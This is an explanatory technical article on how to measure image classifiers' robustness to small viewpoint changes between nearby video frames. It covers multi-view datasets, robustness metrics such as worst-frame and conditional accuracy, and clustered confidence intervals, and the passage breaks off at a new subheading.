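# Robustness of image classifiers to viewpoint changes across nearby video frames

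## Background: object classifiers, multi-view datasets and nearby frames

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "fox", "sheep" or "motorcycle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. The best make few mistakes on standard tests, yet their labels can change between two pictures that a person can barely tell apart. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) show a video of a fox in which their object detector (a classifier that also draws a box around each object) labels the animal correctly in one frame and as a sheep in a nearby frame.

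A viewpoint change is a change in the position or direction of the camera relative to the object. A classifier is robust to such a change if the label it assigns stays correct. To test this, researchers pick a starting frame, called the anchor frame, and compare the classifier's label for it with its labels for nearby frames, which show the same object a moment earlier or later, or from a slightly different camera position. Robustness matters most for machines that must act on every frame as it arrives, and Shankar and colleagues give self-driving cars as the example.

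### Scores, labels and accuracy

Most of the experiments from 2018 to 2021 used convolutional neural networks, in which each layer applies small filters to the output of the layer before it. As Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) explain in *Are we done with object recognition?*, the filters pick out edges first, then local patterns, then parts of objects. The last layer produces one number $z_i$ for each class $i$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

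$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest score is the top-1 label, which counts as the classifier's answer.

The top-1 label can change when the scores change a lot or only slightly. If "fox" scores 0.41 and "sheep" 0.40, moving 0.01 from "fox" to "sheep" changes the label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, therefore tracked the score as well as the label. In one of their examples, a video of an otter, a very small change of posture makes the score of the correct class drop abruptly, which a near-tie between classes cannot explain.

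Many newer models have no fixed list of classes in their last layer. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, converts a picture and the name of each candidate class into long lists of numbers called features. It then assigns the picture the class whose features are closest to the picture's own, as Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Not all Views are Created Equal*. Vision-language models answer questions about a picture with text. When any of these systems receives one frame at a time, it has no record of the previous one, so its answers for neighbouring frames need not agree.

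Developers fit a network on a training set and evaluate it on a test set of images held back from training. They usually report per-frame accuracy, the share of test frames that the network classifies correctly. This figure averages over objects, camera positions and lighting conditions, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. For example, if a test set has ten frames of each of 100 objects, a network with 90% per-frame accuracy misclassifies 100 frames. These could be all the frames of ten objects, with no errors on the other 90, or one frame of every object, in which case the network fails on each object from some position.

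### Ways of capturing an object from many sides

General photo collections such as ImageNet, the standard source of training images, typically show each object once. A multi-view object dataset contains images of each physical or virtual object from many camera positions. How its makers capture those images largely determines what a test on the dataset can show.

Turntables give the most control. For *iLab-20M* (2016), Borji, Izadi and Itti placed toy vehicles on a motorised plate beneath a semicircular arch that held eleven webcams. The plate stopped at eight positions in a full turn, and at each stop the cameras took pictures under five lighting conditions and at three focus settings, giving 11 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 images of each toy on each printed background. The team switched off automatic exposure, white balance and focus so that these settings would not change by themselves between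 shots. However, neighbouring stops are 45 degrees apart, far more than a camera usually moves between two video frames. Most turntable collections also lack any view of an object's underside. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) introduced videos of objects in people's hands to fill this gap.

Amazon-Berkeley Objects, a collection of household products from Amazon's catalogue, offers much finer steps. Most of its "spins" have 72 views at 5-degree steps. Michalkiewicz and colleagues describe them as renderings, which are images computed from a 3D model. Amazon, which publishes the data, describes them as turntable photographs, and its account is safer to rely on. Amazon lists sequences of 24 and 72 images, and its totals imply that 93 of the 8,209 sequences have 24. The collection also has 3D models of 7,953 products, from which a graphics program can produce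 a view from any camera position without changing the light or the background.

In an evenly spaced spin, the angle between two views follows from their places in the sequence. For views number $i$ and $j$ out of 72, with $k = |i - j|$, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) gives it as

$$\theta = 5^{\circ} \times \min(k,\ 72 - k)$$

The minimum is needed because the shorter path between two views may cross the start of the sequence. For example, views 0 and 71 are one step apart.

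Hand-held recording gives up some of this precision in return for more natural pictures. For iCubWorld Transformations, Pasquale and colleagues had a person show objects to the humanoid robot iCub, whose cameras tracked and recorded them. In four separate sequences, the person turned the object within the image plane, turned it in depth, moved it nearer and farther, and carried it around the robot so that the background changed. A fifth sequence mixed all of these movements. The team repeated the series on a second day, under somewhat different light. For CO3D (Common Objects in 3D), paid online workers moved the camera instead of the object, filming it from all sides.

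Nobody marks off degrees while filming by hand, so the camera positions have to come from software. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, did this for part of MVImgNet, a collection of over 6.5 million frames in 238 categories. They used COLMAP, a program that estimates camera positions from the images themselves, and computed the angle between two frames from the matrix $R$ that rotates one camera's direction into the other's:

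$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathrm{trace}(R) - 1}{2}\right)$$

The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. When both cameras have the same orientation, the trace is 3 and the angle is zero. The formula measures only rotation, so the angle is also zero when a camera moves sideways without turning, even though its position relative to the object has changed.

Ordinary web video is the most varied and least controlled source. YouTube-BoundingBoxes consists of 15-to-20-second segments chosen because they are unedited and show objects in natural settings. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) took anchor frames from it, along with the five frames on either side at 15 frames per second. ImageNet-Vid is similar but labels the object classes in every frame, whereas YouTube-BoundingBoxes has one label per second. Neither dataset includes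 a measured camera path, so "nearby" here means close in time.

| Dataset | Capture | Size | Gap between neighbouring views |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-20M | Turntable and 11 fixed cameras | 704 toys, about 21.8 million images | 45° per stop of the plate |
| Amazon-Berkeley Objects, spins | Turntable | 8,209 sequences, 586,584 images | 5° in most sequences |
| iCubWorld Transformations | Object in a person's hand, robot's cameras | 200 objects in 20 categories, about 150 frames per sequence (300 if mixed) | 1/8 second |
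| CO3D | Hand-held video around an object | About 19,000 objects in 50 categories, 1.5 million images | Depends on the person filming |
| YouTube-BoundingBoxes | Web video | 380,000 segments from 210,000 videos, 24 classes | 1/15 second as Gu and colleagues sampled it |

### What a small camera movement changes

In a simple camera model, a point at sideways distance $X$ and depth $Z$ from the camera appears $x = fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 224 pixels wide, which is a common input size for classifiers, $f$ is about 194.

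Turning the camera without moving it shifts every part of the scene by nearly the same amount. One degree moves the centre of the picture by $194 \times \tan 1^{\circ}$, or 3.4 pixels, so a one-pixel shift corresponds to a turn of about 0.3 degrees. Shifman and Weiss (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that such a turn also removes a strip of the scene from one side of the image and adds a new strip on the other. They imitate this effect by cutting slightly different 224-pixel squares out of a 256-pixel image. In one example, the score that DINOv2, a model trained on a very large image collection, gives to "golf ball" varies widely across 32 such squares, although the ball is completely visible in all of them.

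Moving the camera to a new place does more than shift the picture. Suppose the camera slides one centimetre sideways, with a mug one metre away and a wall four metres away. The mug moves about 1.9 pixels in the image and the wall about 0.5, so the mug covers a slightly different piece of wall. Parts of the mug itself, such as the handle, can come into view or vanish behind its body. Moving closer enlarges the mug, and enlarges its near side more than its far side. On shiny surfaces the reflections slide as well. (A turntable differs here from a moving camera. The object turns while the lamps stand still, so the shading on matt surfaces changes too.)

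The same change in camera angle can alter an image by different amounts, depending on the starting angle. A flat painting seen at an angle $\varphi$ from straight ahead appears at roughly $\cos\varphi$ of its full width. Going from 0 to 5 degrees narrows it by 0.4%. Going from 85 to 90 degrees reduces it from about 9% of its full width to nothing, leaving only the edge of the painting's frame visible. Michalkiewicz and colleagues use this example to illustrate an accidental viewpoint, a camera position that hides an object's three-dimensional shape.

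In a video, other things change along with the camera position. The object may move, as the otter does. Fast motion blurs the image, the focus drifts, the camera adjusts its exposure, and compression leaves faint artefacts that differ from frame to frame. Some of these changes can alter a model's answer even when the camera stays still. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied subtle exposure shifts to images from a science-question benchmark and found that the final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those are vision-language models working through several steps of reasoning, which is harder than naming an object, so the rates do not apply to plain classification, but they are still a good reason for caution about causes. A wrong label in the next video frame shows that the classifier is unstable in practice,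 but data with known camera positions and constant light are needed to establish that viewpoint caused the error.

### Small viewpoint changes, unusual poses and adversarial perturbations

Recognising objects across small viewpoint changes is a different problem from recognising them in unusual poses. An upside-down chair is hard for a classifier trained on upright chairs, even if the camera never moves. Michalkiewicz and colleagues give the example of a mattress seen from the front, which a model can mistake for a closed laptop because closed laptops are much more common than mattresses from that angle in the training data. *ObjectNet* (2019) measures this difficulty with a test set of random object rotations, backgrounds and camera viewpoints, and the performance of recognition systems of the time fell by 40–45% on it. Tests of small viewpoint changes compare two neighbouring views, both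 of which can be in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same range of objects, cameras and lighting as the training images. The two problems overlap when a small camera movement leads from a familiar view to a rare one.

Adversarial perturbations are changes to pixel values that an attacker computes for a particular image so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker usually has to keep every pixel value within a small distance of the original, often 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Neighbouring video frames almost always differ by more than this limit. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and recorded the largest difference in any pixel value for each pair. The mean was 213, and only 1.6% of the pairs stayed within the adversarial limit. Frames that look alike can differ this much because when a bright edge moves by one pixel across a dark background,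 the pixel it reaches goes from nearly black to nearly white. A guarantee against adversarial perturbations therefore covers very few of the changes that a moving camera produces.

Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel shifts are also artificial, but they aren't tuned to the network. Azulay and Weiss apply the same kind of shift to every image and count how often the network's answer changes. Some experiments with rendered objects do search for inputs that fool the network, as an attacker would, but they vary the camera position instead of pixel values.

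### Conditions for a fair test

A change in the classifier's answer between two frames counts as a failure only if the correct label is the same in both and a person finds the two views alike. Nearby frames don't always meet these conditions, because the object may leave the picture or the camera may turn so fast that the next frame shows something quite different. The original labels can also be incomplete, which makes a correct answer look like an error.

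Shankar and colleagues checked both conditions by hand. Four annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs of anchor and nearby frames, one pair at a time, because people easily miss large changes when watching a whole sequence. They rejected a pair if its label was wrong, if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the frames. They rejected about 19% of the pairs. They also added missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 anchor frames kept from YouTube-BoundingBoxes.

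Turntable views all share the same label because they show the same object, but researchers still need to check that the views look alike. Two views of a car 45 degrees apart look different to anyone. Even a 5-degree step fails this check if it ends at an accidental viewpoint, such as the edge-on view of a painting. It would be unreasonable to expect a classifier to recognise the painting from that view.

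### Frame-level and object-level splits

Test results also depend on how researchers divide the images between training and testing. In a frame-level split, they assign each frame at random, so frames of the same object end up in both sets. Suppose each object has 72 views at 5-degree steps and a fifth of all frames go into the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a test view are also test views is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test views have a training image of the same object five degrees away, so a classifier may score well by remembering particular objects.

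An object-level split puts all frames of an object in the same subset. In *iLab-2M*, Leksut split about 1.75 million images derived from iLab-20M this way, with 70% for training, 15% for validation (used to tune a model's settings) and 15% for testing. To do well on the test, a network must recognise toy buses it has never seen, from any of 30 camera and turntable positions.

Some datasets take an intermediate approach, splitting training and test data by recording session or by video. In *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects in eleven sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, and set aside three sessions for testing. Every test object also appears in the training set, in other surroundings. Their main task requires this overlap because the network has to identify the individual object, such as one of five similar mugs, and it can't identify an object that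 wasn't in its training data. Gu and colleagues split YouTube-BoundingBoxes by video, which keeps neighbouring frames together, although two videos of the same dog could still be divided between the training and test sets.

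## How failures between nearby frames are measured

Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier assigns to an anchor frame $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $x'$ be a frame near $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Per-frame accuracy is the average of $\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$ over all test frames. Several other measures use groups of frames, and the ranking of two classifiers can depend on which measure a study reports.

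### Accuracy after a correct anchor frame

Gu and colleagues point out that the difference in accuracy between anchor frames and nearby frames is uninformative for video, because both groups come from the same videos and are equally hard. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 anchor frames and 100 of the 1,000 frames that follow them, the difference is zero whether the errors fall on the same 100 objects or on 200 different ones.

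Gu and colleagues therefore keep only the anchor frames that the classifier gets right, and compute how often it also gets the nearby frame right. This is conditional accuracy:

$$P\big(f(x')=y \mid f(x)=y\big)=\frac{\text{pairs with both frames right}}{\text{pairs with the anchor frame right}}$$

In the example, conditional accuracy is 100% if the errors fall on the same objects and 800/900, or 89%, if they fall on different ones. The calculation requires correct labels and pairs of frames at a chosen distance. It leaves out every object whose anchor frame the classifier gets wrong, so never recognising a sheep doesn't lower a classifier's score. It also averages over pairs, so it doesn't show whether the errors belong to a few objects or to many.

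Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, use a variant with a fixed reference view. They render each object in a pose that classifiers find easy, keep the correct predictions, and compute the share that stay correct when the object or the camera turns. They condition on correct predictions for a different reason. Networks trained on photographs lose varying amounts of accuracy on rendered images, and conditioning removes much of that difference. However, the result depends on the choice of reference view, and it measures how far correct classification extends from an easy view, not how often predictions differ between two arbitrary neighbouring frames.

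### The worst frame in a set

Shankar and colleagues test every nearby frame and count an anchor frame as a success only if the classifier gets all of them right. For $n$ anchor frames, worst-frame accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in N_k(x_i)}\mathbb{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

Here $N_k(x_i)$ contains the frames up to $k$ places before or after the anchor frame ("pm" stands for plus/minus) that human reviewers accepted as similar to it. The minimum is 1 if the classifier labels every frame in the set correctly and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. If a frame shows several labelled objects, any of their labels counts as correct. For object detectors, Shankar and colleagues replace each anchor frame with the nearby frame that has the lowest average precision, which measures how well the detector both finds and names the objects.

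The accuracy drop is accuracy on anchor frames minus worst-frame accuracy. It can make a weak classifier look more robust than it is, because a weak classifier has fewer correct answers to lose. For example, a classifier that falls from 90% to 75% drops 15 points and keeps 83% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 38% drops only 12 points but keeps 76%. This also happens with real networks. In Shankar and colleagues' results, a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations has a smaller drop than an ordinary one (13.5 points against 15.0) but keeps a slightly smaller share of its accuracy (75% against 78%).

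Worst-frame accuracy doesn't show how long a failure lasts. One wrong frame in twenty costs as much as twenty wrong frames.

### Sampling and searching for failing views

A recorded video has a finite number of nearby frames, so a computer can check them all. A rendered object has an unlimited number of nearby views, and so does a photograph that a program can rotate and shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, deal with this by drawing $K$ random changes for each image and keeping the one on which the classifier does worst. If $T(x,\delta)$ is the image $x$ after the change $\delta$, worst-of-$K$ accuracy is

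$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j=1,\dots,K}\mathbb{1}\big[f(T(x_i,\delta_{ij}))=y_i\big]$$

With $K=1$, this measure is the accuracy under one random change. As $K$ grows, it approaches the result of an exhaustive search. Engstrom and colleagues also searched exhaustively over a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotations, 775 combinations in all.

Random draws can easily miss rare failures. If a share $p$ of the allowed changes makes the classifier mislabel an image, $K$ draws include at least one such change with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p=1\%$, this probability is about 10% with ten draws and 63% with a hundred. On average, worst-of-$K$ accuracy is therefore higher than accuracy against the true worst case.

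A classifier's measured robustness can depend on whether the test uses a random change or the worst one. Shifman and Weiss scored the same models both ways, checking whether the label stays the same when a crop of the image moves slightly. DINOv2's label stays the same for 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts, and for 93.5% of images it stays the same under the worst one-pixel shift. At a shift size of nine pixels, the two figures are 95.9% and 84.2%. The larger shift size therefore lowers the random-shift score by 1.7 points and the worst-case score by 9.3 points.

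Instead of drawing changes at random, a program can use the classifier's earlier answers to decide where to look next. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, do this with the camera and lights around a rendered object, and report the attack rate:

$$\text{attack rate}=\frac{\text{starting images near which the search finds an error}}{\text{starting images, all of them correct}}$$

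A low attack rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the search is weak. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts that cause errors, following the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest) found far fewer failures than the grid did, because it got stuck on minor peaks in the error. The same method works very well for adversarial changes to pixel values. The attack rate also depends on how long the search runs, and Madan and colleagues stop after 15 rounds.

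Their attack rate also has no fixed radius. The search outputs the distance it had to move the camera, so readers need that distance along with the rate. The samples are small because rendering is slow. Each run starts from 20 images, and the published figure is the average of ten runs. If the true rate is 70%, one run has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and averaging ten runs with fresh images reduces it to about 3.

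No search can prove that failures are absent, but formal verification tries to. It calculates limits on every pixel value over a whole range of camera movements, then tries to prove that the label cannot change within those limits. So far the ranges are tiny. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses camera movements of around 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees, and networks of four or six layers that take images of 32 by 56 pixels. The 5-degree step of a product turntable is 20,000 times larger than that rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives such limits for homographies, the mappings between two pictures of a flat surface, and applies them to a classifier that recognises runways.

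### Measures that need no correct labels

The measures so far require someone to label the frames (Shifman and Weiss's is an exception, since it compares the classifier only with itself). Much more video is available without labels, and for that the simplest measure is the rate at which the classifier changes its answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call it the flip probability. For $M$ sequences of $T$ frames each,

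$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{M(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_t)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{t-1})\big]$$

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" measures flip probability, which is how often a classifier's predicted label changes from one frame to the next. It uses sequences made from single photographs, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time or tilting it as if the camera had turned slightly. Flip probability doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so a classifier that calls a fox a sheep in every frame has a flip probability of zero, and a switch between two wrong labels counts as much as a switch from a right label to a wrong one.

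Comparisons must stay within a sequence. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses 10,000 sequences of 31 frames, which give 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 neighbouring pairs. Joining all the frames into one list would add 9,999 pairs of unrelated images.

For a slow camera movement, the measured rate of label changes depends on which frames are compared. Suppose the label changes once, at frame 16 of 31, and never changes back. Comparing each frame with the previous one gives 1 change in 30 pairs, or 3%. Comparing each frame with the first gives 16 in 30, or 53%. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare with the first frame only for random noise, where the frames have no natural order. They also divide a classifier's flip probability by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and call the result the flip rate, so a flip rate of 50% means half as many changes as AlexNet makes.

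Researchers disagree about whether to include the classifier's scores. To rule out near-ties as the explanation for label changes, Azulay and Weiss report the average absolute change in the top class's score alongside the rate of label changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich leave scores out because networks differ in calibration, meaning how closely their scores match their actual success rates. For example, if a small camera movement reduces a two-class network's lead of "fox" over "sheep" from 2 to 1 before the softmax step, the score for "fox" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A second network whose pre-softmax outputs are twice as large assigns the same label to every picture, but its score falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. Score changes are therefore useful for examining one network but a poor basis for ranking several.

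*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures stability by the standard deviation of the true label's score across a video. The same caution applies here, because the standard deviation is also zero for a network that gives the true label the same low score in every frame.

Some models produce features and no labels. For these, Michalkiewicz and colleagues compare the features from neighbouring camera positions. If $\varphi(v)$ is the feature vector for the view from position $v$, and $N(v,r)$ is the set of views within a camera radius $r$, the instability score is

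$$\text{ins}(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u\in N(v,r)}\left(1-\frac{\varphi(v)\cdot\varphi(u)}{\lVert\varphi(v)\rVert\,\lVert\varphi(u)\rVert}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The score requires camera positions but no class labels. Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a view unstable if its score is above the 97th percentile for that model and dataset. This definition makes about 3% of views unstable for every model, so the share of unstable views can't show which model is more robust. The label is useful for finding the worst views of a given model.

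Features can also change without changing the label if they stay well inside one class's region, while a very small change near a boundary can switch the label. Shifman and Weiss measured changes in both features and labels. They treated a change in the features as negligible if the picture's closest match among 1,300 images of the same class stayed the same after the shift. For DINOv2, the closest match stayed the same in 84.8% of random one-pixel shifts, and the label in 97.6%.

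*Instant Video Models* (2025) defines stability the same way for labels and features, as the negative sum of the distances between consecutive outputs, averaged over videos. If the distance is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, the sum is the number of label changes. Longer videos score worse because the distances are summed, so scores are comparable only between videos of similar length.

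### Why per-frame accuracy does not settle worst-frame accuracy

If a classifier mislabels a share $e$ of all frames in a set of $n$ objects with $m$ frames each, it mislabels $enm$ frames. An object fails the worst-frame test if the classifier mislabels at least one of its frames, so each failing object has between 1 and $m$ mislabeled frames.

The number of failing objects is largest if no two errors fall on the same object. Then $enm$ objects fail, or all $n$ if $enm$ exceeds $n$. It is smallest if the errors fill whole objects, which makes $enm/m=en$ failing objects. Dividing by $n$ and subtracting from 1 gives the limits for worst-frame accuracy $W$:

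$$\max(0,\ 1-me)\ \le\ W\ \le\ 1-e$$

If errors occur independently in each frame with probability $e$, the classifier gets all $m$ frames of an object right, and the object passes, with probability $(1-e)^m$. For 20 frames per object, the pass probabilities are as follows.

| Per-frame accuracy | Lowest possible worst-frame accuracy | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
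| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |

A classifier with 95% per-frame accuracy may classify every frame correctly for 95% of objects or for none. To guarantee 99% worst-frame accuracy from the average alone, a developer would need 99.95% per-frame accuracy.

Where a classifier's worst-frame accuracy falls within the range depends on how its errors are spread across objects. Objects with at least one wrong frame have $me/(1-W)$ wrong frames on average, where $m$ is the number of frames per object, $e$ is the per-frame error rate, and $W$ is the worst-frame accuracy. With 20 frames per object and 95% per-frame accuracy, this average is ten if worst-frame accuracy is 90% and about 1.6 if it is 36%.

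The figure $(1-e)^m$ assumes independent errors, so it is a reference point, not a prediction. If some objects are harder than others, worst-frame accuracy rises above it. For example, if half the objects have a 2% error rate per frame and the other half have none, the average error is still 1%, but worst-frame accuracy is 83% instead of 82%. Errors that come in long runs raise it further. A value below the independent figure means that errors are spread more evenly than chance would spread them, as would happen if nearly every object had one bad angle.

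### Two classifiers with the same per-frame accuracy

In a hypothetical test, a camera films each of 100 objects from 20 positions along a small loop, so that the last frame is next to the first and all 20 frames look alike. Two classifiers each mislabel 20 of the 2,000 frames. One gives the same wrong label to all 20 frames of a single object, while the other mislabels one frame for each of 20 objects.

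To calculate an instability score, suppose that the features of neighbouring frames are 0.02 apart when the labels agree and 0.50 apart when the labels differ. For the worst-frame and search results, the whole loop counts as one set of nearby frames, and each frame serves as the anchor frame in turn.

| Measure | Errors fill one object | One error on each of 20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame accuracy | 99% | 99% |
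| Conditional accuracy, one step away | 100% | 99.0% |
| Worst-frame accuracy | 99% | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 19 points |
| Worst-of-5 accuracy (five different frames, drawn at random) | 99% | 95% on average |
| Attack rate, if the search checks the whole loop | 0% | 19.2% |
| Label changes between neighbouring frames | 0% | 2% |
| Average instability score | 0.020 | 0.030 |

Each of the 20 failing objects has 19 correct frames, and a search from any of these frames succeeds. That makes 380 successful searches from 1,980 correct starting frames, an attack rate of 19.2%. The label-change count includes two errors for each failing object because the label switches to the wrong class and then back.

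The classifier that misclassifies one object in every frame gets a perfect result on four of these measures, so stability measures need to be reported with accuracy. Its errors are also harder to correct, because a majority vote over three consecutive frames would correct all the scattered errors but doesn't help when every frame is wrong. Scattered errors are worse for a machine that must act on a single frame, such as one that brakes as soon as it detects an obstacle, since they affect 20 objects instead of one.

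### How the ranking can reverse

In that example, conditional accuracy and worst-frame accuracy rank the same classifier higher, but they can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose two other classifiers classify all 100 anchor frames correctly, and each anchor frame has 20 neighbours, ten on either side.

The classifier with more scattered errors makes one error on each of 60 objects, with three of these errors at each of the 20 positions. Its conditional accuracy is 97% at every distance, and its worst-frame accuracy is 40%. The classifier with more concentrated errors misclassifies every neighbour of ten objects and makes no errors on the rest. Its conditional accuracy is 90% at every distance, and its worst-frame accuracy is also 90%. The scattered classifier therefore scores 7 points higher on conditional accuracy but 50 points lower on worst-frame accuracy.

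Conditional accuracy at distance $k$ considers only the frames exactly $k$ places away, while worst-frame accuracy counts errors in any frame up to $k$ places away. Shankar and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two sets of videos that have equal conditional accuracy but very different worst-frame accuracy. They think their use of worst-frame accuracy, the stricter measure, is the main reason they found larger drops than Gu and colleagues did. Both measures are valid, but conditional accuracy gives the chance that a classifier is correct on one particular later frame, while worst-frame accuracy gives the chance that it is correct on every frame in the interval.

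### Choices that change the score

Adding frames to a set can only lower worst-frame accuracy or leave it unchanged. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of being misclassified, worst-frame accuracy would be 90% for 10 frames, 82% for 20 and 55% for 60. Errors on neighbouring frames are far from independent, so filming the same movement at a higher frame rate should lower the score by less than this. Still, worst-frame accuracy is impossible to interpret without the number of frames.

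The time span matters too. The five frames that Gu and colleagues take on each side cover about a third of a second, and so do the ten that Shankar and colleagues take at around 30 frames per second. But the videos in ImageNet-Vid range from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames last 1.1 seconds in the slowest and 0.17 seconds in the fastest. Shankar and colleagues separately checked the three most common frame rates, which cover 89% of the videos, and found similar drops.

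Distances in camera space are also hard to compare. Ruiz and colleagues raise the camera in steps of 5 degrees but turn the object in steps of 15 and move the camera around it in steps of 30, so only some of their results concern small changes. Madan and colleagues give camera movements as a percentage of the range of the camera settings. In their scenes the camera is between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre, so each coordinate spans 16 units. If 1% means 0.16 units, moving the camera sideways by that amount changes the viewing direction by about 1 degree at a distance of 8 units and about 18 degrees at 0.5 units.

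Human review affects worst-frame accuracy more than average accuracy. Suppose 1% of nearby frames have a wrong label or no longer show the object. A perfect classifier would lose about 1 point of conditional accuracy. But a set of 20 nearby frames would have a $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%, chance of containing at least one faulty frame, so the classifier's worst-frame accuracy would fall to 82%. This is why Shankar and colleagues' annotators met to re-examine every pair that one of them had marked as dissimilar, mislabelled or unsure, and kept a pair as similar only if a strict majority agreed. Removing the pairs that failed this review reduced the accuracy drop of their best network from 16.2 to 14.6 points on one test set and from 10.0 to 8.2 on the other, so most of the drop remained.

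The worst frame is usually chosen separately for each classifier, which is the right choice for estimating how often that classifier fails on at least one of the nearby frames. Shankar and colleagues also built a shared set by choosing, for each anchor frame, the neighbour that the largest number of their models misclassified. All models are then tested on the same frames, so differences between their scores can't come from different test images. A model can't score lower on the shared frames than on its own worst frames, and the drops were smaller, though still substantial. The shared set also depends on which models were used to select it, so a new model with unusual weaknesses could look robust on it.

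### Confidence intervals when frames belong to the same object

Twenty frames of one mug carry much less information than one frame each of twenty mugs. In *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, for example, Orzeł-Łomozik, Łomozik and colleagues (2026) have 2,170 frames of heart ultrasound but only 217 clips, and they warn that frames from the same clip are not independent samples. The usual formula for the standard error does not account for this dependence.

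Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for language-model tests whose questions come in groups, and it works equally well for frames grouped by object. Let $s_{i,c}$ be 1 if frame $i$ of object $c$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\bar s$ be the average, and let $F$ be the total number of frames. Apart from a negligible term, the clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{F}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

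The inner sum adds up the deviations within an object before squaring, so errors on the same object raise the standard error more than errors scattered across objects. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points for both classifiers in the table above. The clustered formula gives 0.20 points for the classifier whose errors are scattered over 20 objects and 1.0 for the one that fails on every frame of one object. Both have a per-frame accuracy of 99%, but the clustered standard error is five times as large for the second because all its errors come from one object. In real language-model tests, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as the usual ones.

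Even the corrected formula can mislead when few objects fail. If one object in 100 fails, a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors around the 99% success rate extends to almost 101%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, clustered or not, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which holds only for large samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes, and in the same example it runs from 94.6% to just under 100%.

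Shankar and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals for worst-frame accuracy. This method suits their design because each video has one anchor frame and contributes a single yes or no. If every frame were an anchor, the sets of nearby frames would overlap and the intervals would be too narrow. Conditional accuracy and label-change rates combine many frame pairs from one object, so they need another method, such as resampling whole objects with replacement and recalculating the score each time. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* does this with clusters of frames from driving video.

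The confidence interval for a drop in accuracy should be calculated from the change in each object's result, because both accuracies are measured on the same objects. Suppose a classifier gets 85% of 1,000 anchor frames right, one per object, and has a worst-frame accuracy of 70%. Treating these as results from two separate tests gives a 95% interval of ±3.6 points around the 15-point drop. If each object's set of frames includes its anchor, 150 objects go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right. Using these per-object differences narrows the interval to ±2.2 points. Miller recommends the same paired method for comparing two models on one test, since models tend to fail on the same items.

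## Evidence from ordinary videos

Until 2019, the evidence that classifiers' predictions change between video frames came from a small number of clips. Two groups then measured the problem on thousands of ordinary videos. Gu and colleagues found that the best classifiers lost about 3 points of accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Shankar and colleagues, who used some of the same frames, reported a median loss of 16 points on one test set and 10 on another. Most of the difference comes from the groups' use of different measures, but the figure of 10 also does not match Shankar and colleagues' own table of results.

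### Conditional accuracy in YouTube clips

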